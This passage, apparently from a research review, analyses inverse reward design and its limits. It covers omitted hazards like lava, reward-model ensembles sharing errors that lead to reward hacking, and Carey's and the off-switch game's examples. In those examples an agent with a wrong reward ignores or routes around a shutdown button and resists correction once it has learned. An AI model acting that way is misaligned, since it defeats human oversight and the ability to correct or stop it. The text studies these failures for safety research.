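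The proof uses the same exchange of resources. It starts from the state that the incomplete objective ranks highest among all attainable states with at least a given utility. If an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, the agent can still raise its score from there by lowering that attribute to raise a mentioned one. An agent that optimises fully must therefore end up below the given utility.

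The theorem concerns a fixed objective, but it also covers some cautious agents. If all of Rob's sampled rewards depend on the same J attributes and increase with each of them, then the minimum of those rewards also increases with each attribute. Planning for the worst case therefore means maximising another incomplete objective of the kind the theorem describes. The argument fails when the sampled rewards differ on whether more of an attribute is good, as they do for lava when Rob has a lava feature.

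The assumption about resources also matters. Community well-being suffers in the example because it competes with revenue for the same attention. Lava doesn't compete with anything. It harms Rob only if it lies on a good route, so an agent without a lava feature would be unharmed on a map with no lava near the shortest path. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result therefore applies better to omitted values that an agent can use up than to omitted dangers that it may or may not meet.

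### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information it would take for designers to put everything that matters into the objective. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest average proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two uninformed agents. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is extremely capable but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, and may rearrange the world to get it. The researchers assume that the first agent does much better on average by the true reward, and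 they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two.

Their theorem sets a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × (a factor that grows with the bits needed to identify one safe outcome)

An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent which fully understands its environment could bring the outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the highest attainability among the outcomes.

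The two quantities multiply because the designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which each outcome receives one of L labels at random, and only outcomes with one particular label turn out to be attainable. The proxy contains no information about which label that will be, so its highest-ranked outcome under each label has to be safe often enough. In effect, the designer has to identify safe outcomes L times. For their coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

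These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the comparison value for the misdirected agent is 0.01, and any given outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. The formula then gives a requirement of about 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes), which is smaller than many photo files. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible outcomes, or if each one is far harder to attain than assumed here.

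The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about any other. Designers use features to avoid this situation. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 50 readings, 50 weights would specify it completely. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement can remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But this version does not cover a reward that varies smoothly with a few measurements. The theorem is most relevant where people's values do not reduce to a short list of features, which is also where a designer is most likely to leave something out.

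### Does the theorem cover a worst-case planner?

Marklund and colleagues state their result for an agent that maximises a single reward function, fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Inverse reward design keeps many candidate reward functions and plans for the least favourable one. In a deterministic world, each plan leads to one outcome, and Rob scores that outcome by the lowest value that any sampled reward function gives it. These scores themselves form a single reward function, which Rob maximises. So if Rob drew its samples before learning about the deployment environment, the theorem covers it under the same assumptions as any other agent.

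The question is harder when a plan's outcome depends on chance. A planner may then average each candidate reward over the plan's possible outcomes and judge the plan by the lowest average, and there may be no single reward function that reproduces its choices. However, a lemma in the proof suggests that the limit still holds. It shows that an agent maximising the average true reward, given a proxy, does at least as well by the true reward, on average, as an agent maximising the proxy itself. The first agent should also do at least as well as any planner that ranks plans by their outcomes and has received all its information about the designer in advance. Planning for the worst case uses that information differently but doesn't add to it. This inference from the lemma goes beyond the theorem as stated.

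Inverse reward design may not meet the theorem's other conditions. The theorem requires that, once the true reward is known, the proxy provides no further information about the deployment environment. But the posterior also depends on the training environment, and Alice presumably chose a test site that resembled the places where Rob would work. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that keeps learning the designer's preferences while it acts, an approach that Marklund and colleagues regard as a promising way to avoid their result.

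An agent can also escape the limit by standing still when its candidates disagree. In the model, standing still is harmless whatever the designer wants, so the agent needs no information about her wishes to choose it. This could protect Rob from lava that it can distinguish from dirt. But if the features can't express a hazard, the candidates don't disagree, so Rob keeps moving.

### When the designer has the wrong picture of the world

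The lava example assumes that Rob's uncertainty is about what Alice wants. Filan questioned this when Hadfield-Menell suggested that the red cells might be a magic carpet. He said that whether the cells destroy the robot or carry it to the target is a question about what happens there, not about what Alice values. He offered a version in which the reward does matter, where the robot can cross the lava unharmed but people who touch the robot afterwards burn their hands.

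Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, examine what happens when the designer and the agent have different beliefs about the effects of actions. They describe the designer's expectations as limits on how often the agent should visit certain states, such as never entering one state and reaching another at least sometimes. The designer considers a reward adequate if every plan she thinks the agent might choose under it would meet her expectations. The reward is misspecified if some plan that is optimal in the agent's more accurate model would violate them.

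Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases every reward the supervisor would accept is misspecified. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor is mistaken about which is which, so any reward that she considers adequate makes the agent press the unsafe switch. They conclude that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which they describe as looking for a single reward that applies in both the intended and the actual environment.

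The proof depends on attaching rewards to actions taken in states. The agent can take no action in the end states, so the supervisor can reward pressing a switch but not reaching the safe state. A reward based on the features of states would let her give +1 to the safe state and −1 to the unsafe one. An agent that knew the wiring would then press the right switch despite her mistake about the switches. The example therefore doesn't show that differing beliefs would make Lavaland's state-based rewards fail.

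It does identify an assumption that inverse reward design needs. To interpret Alice's proxy, Rob must know what behaviour she expected from it. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell distinguished two readings of the training environment. The training environment may be where the designer tested the robot, which the robot's makers can record. Alice would then have seen the robot press the wrong switch and changed her reward. Or it may be the environment the designer imagined, which Rob would have to estimate. Under this second reading, a mistaken belief can survive untested and mislead Rob about what her reward was for.

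Mechergui and Sreedharan also compared their approach with inverse reward design in five kinds of gridworld, including one with a movable walkway that the person doesn't know about. The plans from inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the type and size of grid. But to save computing time, they replaced the posterior with a single reward, which was high for states that every optimal plan in the person's model visits and negative for states that none of them visits. An agent with a single reward has no uncertainty to make it cautious, so these results are weak evidence about the method as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it.

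Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that agents infer the person's expectations, which carry over from one model of the world to another even when a reward does not. Their framework assumes that the two models share the same states, or at least that each of the agent's states corresponds to one of the person's. If Rob's states don't separate lava from dirt, Alice's expectation that Rob will stay out of lava has no state to refer to.

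## When every plausible reward approves the harmful action

With a lava detector, Rob's candidate rewards can assign different values to lava but still all rank the short route through it highest. This may happen, for example, when Rob is unsure whether a lava cell carries a small penalty or a large bonus. Approval is unanimous when every reward in the posterior ranks the harmful action at least as high as every alternative. Routes with identical features are the extreme case, because every reward must rank them equally.

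### Why neither caution nor questions help

Suppose the harmful plan h scores at least as high as every other plan ξ under every candidate weight vector w, so that w·φ(h) ≥ w·φ(ξ). Averaging both sides over the posterior preserves the inequality, so a planner that maximises average reward chooses h.

A planner that maximises the worst case does the same. Let v be the candidate that gives h its lowest score. Under v, the alternative ξ scores no higher than h, and the worst score of ξ can't be higher than its score under v. Therefore

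min w·φ(ξ) ≤ v·φ(ξ) ≤ v·φ(h) = min w·φ(h)

Measuring each reward against a baseline doesn't change this result, because it shifts every plan's score by the same amount under a given reward. But the proof requires the planner to judge each whole trajectory by its lowest score across the candidate rewards. A planner that takes the worst case separately at each state, or penalizes plans whose scores differ across those rewards, can reject a plan that ranks first under all of them.

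Rob might also ask Alice before acting. The most that an answer could be worth to Rob is the gain from learning the true weights before choosing a plan:

value of asking = E[max w·φ(ξ)] − max E[w·φ(ξ)]

Both maxima run over the available plans. Here h is the best plan for every plausible w, so both terms equal E[w·φ(h)] and their difference is zero. If asking takes any time, Rob scores higher by not asking.

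The invented route example shows how little this has to do with the amount of uncertainty. The direct route is worth −0.4 plus the lava weight, and the detour is worth −0.8. Changing one of the three sampled lava weights is enough to remove the value of asking:

| Sampled lava weights | Direct route, average | Direct route, worst case | Detour | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.8, +0.7, −2.5 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
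| +1.8, +0.7, −0.2 | +0.37 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

With the upper set of weights, Rob should accept a delay of up to seven steps to learn what Alice thinks of lava. With the lower set, Rob's estimates of lava still range over two points, but the direct route is best under all of them.

Rob's willingness to ask depends on whether any candidate reward favors the detour, how probable that reward is, and how bad the harm is under it. Suppose Rob gives 1% probability to a lava weight of −2.5 and the rest to the lower set. The detour would win by 2.1 points under the −2.5 weight, so an answer is worth 1% of that, or about a fifth of a step. If the weight is −100 instead, an answer is worth about ten steps.

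### How the candidates come to agree

The prior may exclude every reward that would make the harmful action a bad choice. Filan remarked to Hadfield-Menell that inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the true hypothesis. Such an exclusion can look harmless in the code. For example, a programmer might restrict all terrain weights to between −0.3 and +0.3. Crossing lava increases the total reward whenever lava's weight is above −0.4, so every permitted reward favors crossing. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 excludes no weights, but it assigns a probability of only about 0.003% to weights below −0.4.

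Training can also teach Rob to approve a hazard if the designer is wrong about it every time. Suppose Alice thinks puddles are harmless, although they rust Rob's wheels. She writes rewards for six sites with puddles, and each reward sends Rob through them. Say each one lowers the odds of the correct reward, which penalises puddles, by a factor of ten against one that ignores them. Inverse reward design treats a designer's errors as independent, so it multiplies the six factors to get odds of a million to one against the correct reward. But all six rewards reflect the same mistake, so together they justify odds of only about ten to one. A sample of 100 rewards would almost certainly include some that penalise puddles at ten to one, but none at a million to one.

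A reward can also be missing from the sample that Rob plans with even if it has a reasonable probability. If the rewards that give a plan a low score hold 1% of the posterior, 100 independent draws will miss all of them 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 draws, or about 3,000 if those rewards hold only 0.1%. More computing solves this problem, but it can't restore a reward that the prior left out.

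### Reward models that share their errors

Agreement among the candidates can also be misleading when they all learned from the same flawed data. The best evidence comes from language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of responses to score new ones. Several reward models used together form an ensemble, whose members correspond roughly to Rob's sampled rewards.

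Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far such an ensemble protects against reward hacking. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but they often disagreed about responses that a language model had produced to score well on one of them. Combining five reward models therefore helped. When a single reward model was used to pick the best of several candidate summaries, its choice beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time. For an ensemble of five, the figure was 87.3% if the members shared an initial model and 90% if they came from different ones. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high.

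Some errors survived in every ensemble of reward models. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the data for a helpful assistant, but roughly 50% after training against an ensemble. Training against three of the five members individually raised the share as much. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error.

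The counterpart of Rob's worst-case planning is to score each response by the lowest score that any member of the ensemble gives it. This generally did worse than taking the mean or median, although it did slightly better than the mean for summaries with smaller reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated the surviving errors with the mean, so they did not show directly that the minimum would have approved the same lists. Their explanation suggests that it often would, because training pushes responses away from the data that people compared, into regions where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

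*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on the original model's responses, improvements on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It then derives how fast an average of several reward models converges. But averaging works by cancelling errors, so it doesn't remove an error that all the models share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. Suppose each of J judges makes a shared error c plus an error u of its own. Then

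variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges shrinks only the part that contains u, and their disagreement doesn't depend on c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If one raises the assumed true quality of some responses and lowers every judge's error on them by the same amount, the scores don't change. Choosing between the two accounts requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers to mathematics problems.

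Optimisation makes a shared error more harmful. When a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses, Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the score overstates the chosen response's quality grows with the square root of log K. Increasing K from 32 to a million roughly doubles the bound.

The same arithmetic gives an effective number of judges. If their errors have an average correlation ρ, then J judges reduce the variance of the average error as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations for language models that they asked to choose the better of two responses:

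| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent judges. The three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time but made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models, but found higher correlation within a developer than between developers.

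These judges were general models following a prompt, not reward models trained on comparisons, and an effective number measures variance, not the chance that they all approve the same bad response. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports something closer to that failure. It trained a model on school mathematics problems using the verdicts of several evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but later it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed although the solutions were wrong.

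Ensembles are still useful. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The minimum rule was no better than the average. The test used a weak model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

### When the agent ignores the off switch

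A person may notice the danger and try to stop an agent that hasn't asked. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell discussed with Filan, examines when an agent would allow this. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Proposing benefits the robot if it is unsure whether the action is good and expects the person to veto it if it is bad. This is the value of asking, applied to the choice between acting and switching off, and it disappears if acting scores higher than switching off under every candidate reward. If the robot also expects the person to veto some good actions by mistake, it expects a higher reward from acting without letting her decide.

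Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds games in which this happens. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is. In Carey's games, a person recommends actions and the system decides whether to follow. The reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus for a minus in the system's reward formula:

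| Action | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty reward (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

A system with the correct formula gains 0.5 on average from learning θ, so it listens. With the faulty formula, the risky action scores highest for both values of θ, so the system gains nothing from learning θ. Carey's system maximises expected reward, but planning for the worst case would have led to the same choice, because the faulty formula's worst score for the risky action is 2, which is still above 1.

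The system also assumes that the person nearly always recommends the best action and occasionally picks one at random. Under the faulty formula, the risky action is always best, so the system has to treat a recommendation of the safe action as a random pick and learns nothing from it.

The fault occurs together with θ = 1 in 5% of games. Each of these games loses 50 points, which lowers the average over all games by 2.5. No other game earns more than 2, so the average score is negative whatever the person recommends. A shutdown button between the risky action and its consequences doesn't change this, because the faulty system's expected reward is at least 2 for carrying on and 0 for stopping.

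Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the button, the person can recommend the safe action and press the button if the system doesn't follow her recommendation. A working system then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. The losses return if another route to the risky outcome avoids the place where the button works. The hard-coded system accounts for the possibility that the person will press the button, so it takes the other route.

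A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system switch itself off. A shutdown reward exactly equal to what the system expected from continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its total reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it, for example because the system can use the button's parts for something else.

Another proposal has the agent follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if its model fails to predict those orders. Carey's counterexample is an agent that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad version. The person's choices all look like the same action to it, so it predicts them perfectly. After the trial, it performs the bad action indefinitely.

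Earlier theorems showed that an agent does no harm on average by departing from a person's orders, but they assumed that its posterior was correct. A sign error breaks that assumption, and Carey adds that an erroneous prior would cause the same trouble. Because the payoffs and the 10% error rate are invented, the games show that the failure is possible, but not how common it would be. A system that gave the sign error its proper 10% probability would value the risky action at −18.8 and avoid it. But its programmers would have to anticipate that error and every other one that could matter, which Carey argues is intractable. *Human Control* (2023) still lists an inaccurate prior among the reasons such agents may ignore instructions, and reports that no algorithm had yet given a system an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

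### When the agent has learned all it can

Even if the candidate rewards conflict at first, learning may leave the agent with only one, which removes the conflict. The LessWrong entry *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where inverse reward design originated.

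The entry imagines an agent with three possible goals. It believes that people know which goal is right and will pursue it reasonably well if left alone. Suppose each goal has an ideal outcome worth 10 under that goal and 0 under the other two (these numbers, and those in the table, are invented):

| What the agent does | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Pursue one goal at random | 3.3 |
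| Pursue a compromise | 4 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 7 |
| Watch people, learn the goal, then pursue it | 9 |

If the agent could choose only among the options in the upper three rows, it would let people shut it down, even though they are less skilled than it is. The option of learning changes this, because the agent still has reason to find out what people know but no longer needs to leave the decision to them. It may resist even before it has learned the goal, since if it expects to learn the goal later, it already counts being shut down now as a loss.

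Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't restore deference. If the agent can't learn anything about the right goal from people's behaviour, it can't learn anything from their reaching for the off switch. If their behaviour is ambiguous because it serves all the remaining goals fairly well, the agent can probably find an action that serves them all better. And if some uncertainty can never be resolved, the agent averages over it and behaves as though it had one fixed goal.

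All this would be harmless if the agent were sure to learn the right goal. The entry argues that an agent given any prior people currently know how to write is likely to end up with a goal far from what they want. The agent would then resist changes to its prior for the same reason that an agent with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal. It would accept changes only if it believed that its reasoning would go wrong even after accounting for that belief. The entry compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which a man chooses between two cities and Death correctly predicts that he will die in whichever one he chooses. It offers the comparison only as a direction for research.

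Astral Codex Ten illustrates unanimous approval with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure what that colour is. The AI has a reason to ask about the colour, because its candidate goals differ on it, but no reason to ask whether anybody wants paperclips, because all the goals favour them.

### Hadfield-Menell's replies

Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that an agent must at some stage have learned all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that this needn't happen if people's preferences drift. He added that an agent would not need an off switch if its inference was set up correctly and it had truly removed its uncertainty. He also thought it was probably a mistake to create systems whose behaviour tends towards fully rational policies.

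The claim about correct inference is sound if the candidate rewards include the true one. But if the prior is wrong, an agent can become certain of a false reward, because the posterior settles on whichever candidate best fits the evidence, even if none is true. No one can tell from the agent's confidence whether this has happened. Carey wants a shutdown button for cases where every other assurance has failed, including the assurance that the prior was right.

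If preferences drift, an agent stays uncertain about them, and this can break a false agreement among the candidate rewards if the drift can go beyond the original candidates. Suppose Rob is sure that today's lava weight is 0 but expects it to change each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 16 days, the standard deviation is 0.4, and there is a 16% chance that the weight has fallen below −0.4, where the detour becomes better. If the programmer has confined the weight to between −0.3 and +0.3, the detour never becomes better, however long Rob waits. Likewise, θ in Carey's game could flip between 0 and 1 every day, and the faulty system would still always prefer the risky action. Drift also gives an agent a reason to keep watching people, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to let them switch it off.

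The objection to fully rational agents is stronger when the prior is wrong. The proof of unanimous approval concerns agents that choose whatever their rewards rank highest, so it doesn't apply to an agent that obeys an order to stop without first calculating whether it should. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the right amount of calculation depends on how well the designers have identified the relevant features. A self-driving car should not wait for a passenger who is still turning her attention to the road. A system whose designers are less sure of its features should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

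In Carey's game, hard-coded obedience protects the person from a wrong reward formula until the system finds a way round the button. The part of the agent that doesn't optimise therefore has to govern how the agent treats the button, as well as what it does once someone presses it. Hadfield-Menell expects future systems to devote as much of their design to managing goals as to achieving them, but he offers this as a research direction and gives no design. Somebody also has to decide when the agent should stop deferring, and the agent's posterior is no guide to that if all its candidate reward functions already approve the harmful plan.

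## The proposal to enlarge the feature space

Rob cannot penalise lava without a feature that separates it from safe ground, but such a feature can be added after Alice writes her reward. In the invented route example, adding a lava feature makes the candidate rewards give the direct route different values, and cautious planning can use those differences. The new feature can also end unanimous approval if the prior for its weight is wide enough that some sampled reward penalises lava by more than 0.4.

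Someone or something has to identify a missing feature before it can be added. That is difficult for a forgotten hazard, because Alice hasn't mentioned it and her test site doesn't contain it. Researchers have tried to identify missing features using people's corrections, language models and conversation. Another proposal is to start with a representation broad enough to contain whatever people care about.

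### Teaching a feature by hand

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which a person teaches the robot a feature it lacks. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and someone pushes the arm away. The robot has features for the cup's angle and its height above the table. If no weighting of these explains the push well, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several heights and in several directions.

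The robot learns from the order of the states along each trace. It assumes that the order is roughly right, with occasional mistakes:

P(state s has more of the feature than state s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Here φ is a small neural network, which the robot trains to rank earlier states above later ones. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give more than 7,000. Further comparisons train the network to give all starting states similar values, and to do the same for all end states. The robot then adds φ to its features with a weight of zero and adjusts that weight to account for the original push.

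Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer than the traces. Twelve people new to the method then taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's.

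The researchers told these participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people can teach something they know only implicitly, as they would have to when correcting a robot. The method also requires a person to see the danger coming and intervene, so Alice would have to be watching when Rob heads for the lava. A person can safely hold a robot's hand over a laptop to start a trace, but a trace for lava would start with Rob on the lava, so Alice would need a simulator that already contained the hazard.

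A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn before they start work. In that case, the person teaches every feature separately before showing how to combine them. No correction prompts her, so she must think of all the features herself, which Alice failed to do.

### Features that a language model proposes

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use a language model to name missing features. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. The robot learns weights from a person's demonstrations and plans the best trajectory under those weights. ALGAE then gives the language model GPT-4o this trajectory, a demonstration, and a description of the task and surroundings. The prompt labels the robot's trajectory incorrect, and GPT-4o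 proposes one feature to explain what the demonstration did better. In response to a second prompt, it writes code to compute that feature. The robot adds the feature, learns the weights again, and repeats the process until its behaviour matches the demonstration.

One of the test environments was a small version of Lavaland, a grid of 5 by 5 cells with lava to avoid and irrelevant objects such as a ball. The scores below run from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. Peng and colleagues moved either the goal or the lava after training:

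| Source of the reward | Goal moved | Lava moved |
|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language model proposes all features at once | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Language model proposes features and weights | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Learning directly from positions, without named features | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Random trajectory | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ALGAE's perfect score does not show that it can find a forgotten hazard. The lava was present in training, the demonstrations avoided it, and the description listed each object's type and position. The first hint therefore came from the person's behaviour, and the language model only had to describe it. Alice's site had only grass and dirt, so lava could not have made any demonstration differ from Rob's plan. The researchers also decided when to stop adding features by comparing trajectories on the true features, which a real robot would not have.

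The two rows without a contrasting demonstration are more relevant to Alice's problem. They suggest that a language model can identify a hazard from general knowledge, at least when the scene description includes the word "lava". But the model also proposed many irrelevant features. In tests with a real four-legged robot, it included the robot's position relative to every object in the room. ALGAE's advantage also disappeared in one of the harder tasks, in which an arm had to keep a cup away from a person. With a moved goal, ALGAE scored 0.66, against 0.67 for the reward written entirely by the language model.

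Peng and colleagues note that the method works only where the language model's expectations match what the person wants. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and newer ones may name hazards more reliably, but they would still depend on the description they receive. If Rob's software reports lava as dirt, even an excellent language model could not tell from that description that lava is present.

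### Goals that emerge in conversation

A conversation lets an agent bring up a subject the person has not thought of. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), by Ma, Qu and colleagues including Hadfield-Menell, extends the cooperative game that Carey used for his off-switch examples. In the original game, the person has one fixed goal from a known set. In the paper's "open-universe" version, she has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of active goals the agent has satisfied. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" after the agent asks a clarifying question.

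Their program, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals from the latest exchange, including goals the person has implied but not stated. It removes goals that seem unlikely or that the agent has already achieved. One version then ranks the remaining sets of goals by asking the model which set in each pair is more likely. A set's score is its wins divided by the sum of its wins and losses.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the program received 20 candidate goals that included rephrasings of the right answer, pairwise ranking found a right one every time. When it ranked ten candidates that a language model had generated without seeing the options, its top choice matched the right answer only 33.3% of the time. This fits the view that choosing from a list of candidates is much easier than generating the list. However, a language model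 that answered directly from the full question, also without the options, scored 36.7%, so the difficulty of the questions may explain part of the drop.

In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than agents that did not track goals explicitly. Language models played the users from written profiles and scored most of the results against those profiles. The tests therefore did not measure whether a question can bring up a danger the user had never considered.

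The "no dairy" example still shows why conversation could help. Alice didn't think of lava when she wrote the reward, but she can say at once whether Rob should drive through it, so the difficulty is getting Rob to ask.

### Unknown weights and unknown features

Two papers from 2026 are about what a robot should ask when a person has taught it some features badly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

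Their model gives each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attended to that feature:

P(ξ | w*) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

If the β for laptop distance is zero, its weight drops out of the formula, as the lava weight did in Alice's case, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about its value.

The robot finds the neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature the person controls carefully should vary little. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the robot compares each variance with those from simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature. It then picks the set of neglected features that best fits the pattern and asks for new demonstrations, naming what it is unsure of.

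Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while asking for demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. Showing people what the robot had learned lowered it by 0.016, and they often misjudged which feature it had missed. This is some evidence against relying on observers to diagnose a fault, as feature teaching does. The gain depended partly on reweighting the demonstrations based on what people had attended to. When the researchers applied those weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

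In the follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, no longer require the person to demonstrate again. The robot sorts its features into three groups and adjusts the prior for each:

| The robot's diagnosis | Centre of the prior for the weight | Width of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Taken from the demonstrations | Taken from the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | None, since the prior is flat | As wide as the allowed weights |
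| Irrelevant to the task | Zero | Narrow |

The robot then shows the person two trajectories and asks which she prefers. It chooses the pair for which her answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Because most of that uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught features, the pairs tend to differ in those features. The robot can also tell her which features to attend to.

In simulation, this method recovered the true reward faster than the standard one, which keeps what the demonstrations suggested about every feature. The average gain over 20 configurations was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when a robot carrying a kitchen utensil had been poorly taught both how far to stay from a person and where to point the utensil. If the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded what it knew about that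 feature and had to relearn it.

The study with people also had 12 participants, who answered ten questions for each task. The adjusted prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features in every condition, so the study tested the questions but not the diagnosis. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but they did not clearly prefer any of the four conditions.

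Merker and colleagues say they assume a candidate list of features, so their method resolves unknown weights but not unknown features. In their demonstration with a real robot arm carrying a knife, the robot could ask about a cat only because the list already included the distance to the cat and the angle of the knife towards it.

A forgotten hazard can cause trouble even if it is on the list. Alice's site contained no lava, so the number of lava cells was zero in every demonstration, and this lack of variance looks like perfect control. If the simulated demonstrators had worked on a site with lava, the robot would probably conclude that lava had been taught well. If their site had no lava either, their variances would also be zero, and comparing them with Alice's would be useless. The posterior for the lava weight would stay wide, but the robot wouldn't identify lava as something it was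 unsure of. It could ask about lava only if it had trajectories through lava to show.

The filter for irrelevant features is a greater concern. In the earlier paper, the researchers instructed the language model GPT-5.2 to mark a feature as irrelevant whenever its importance was unclear. This saves people from pointless questions about apples and forks, but the model is also likely to mark an obscure hazard as irrelevant. In the follow-up, the robot holds the weight of a feature it judges irrelevant close to zero, whereas inverse reward design is meant to keep such weights uncertain. Holding the weight there resembles the narrow prior that made lava acceptable under every sampled reward.

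### Starting with a representation that covers human values

If an agent can ask only about the features on its list, one solution is to start with so many features that nobody has to name the missing one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a condition for when such a representation is broad enough. The paper starts from the problem that people may misjudge what an AI system did. In one well-known case, evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a learner knew what the evaluators believed they saw, it could treat their praise as evidence that they value grasping.

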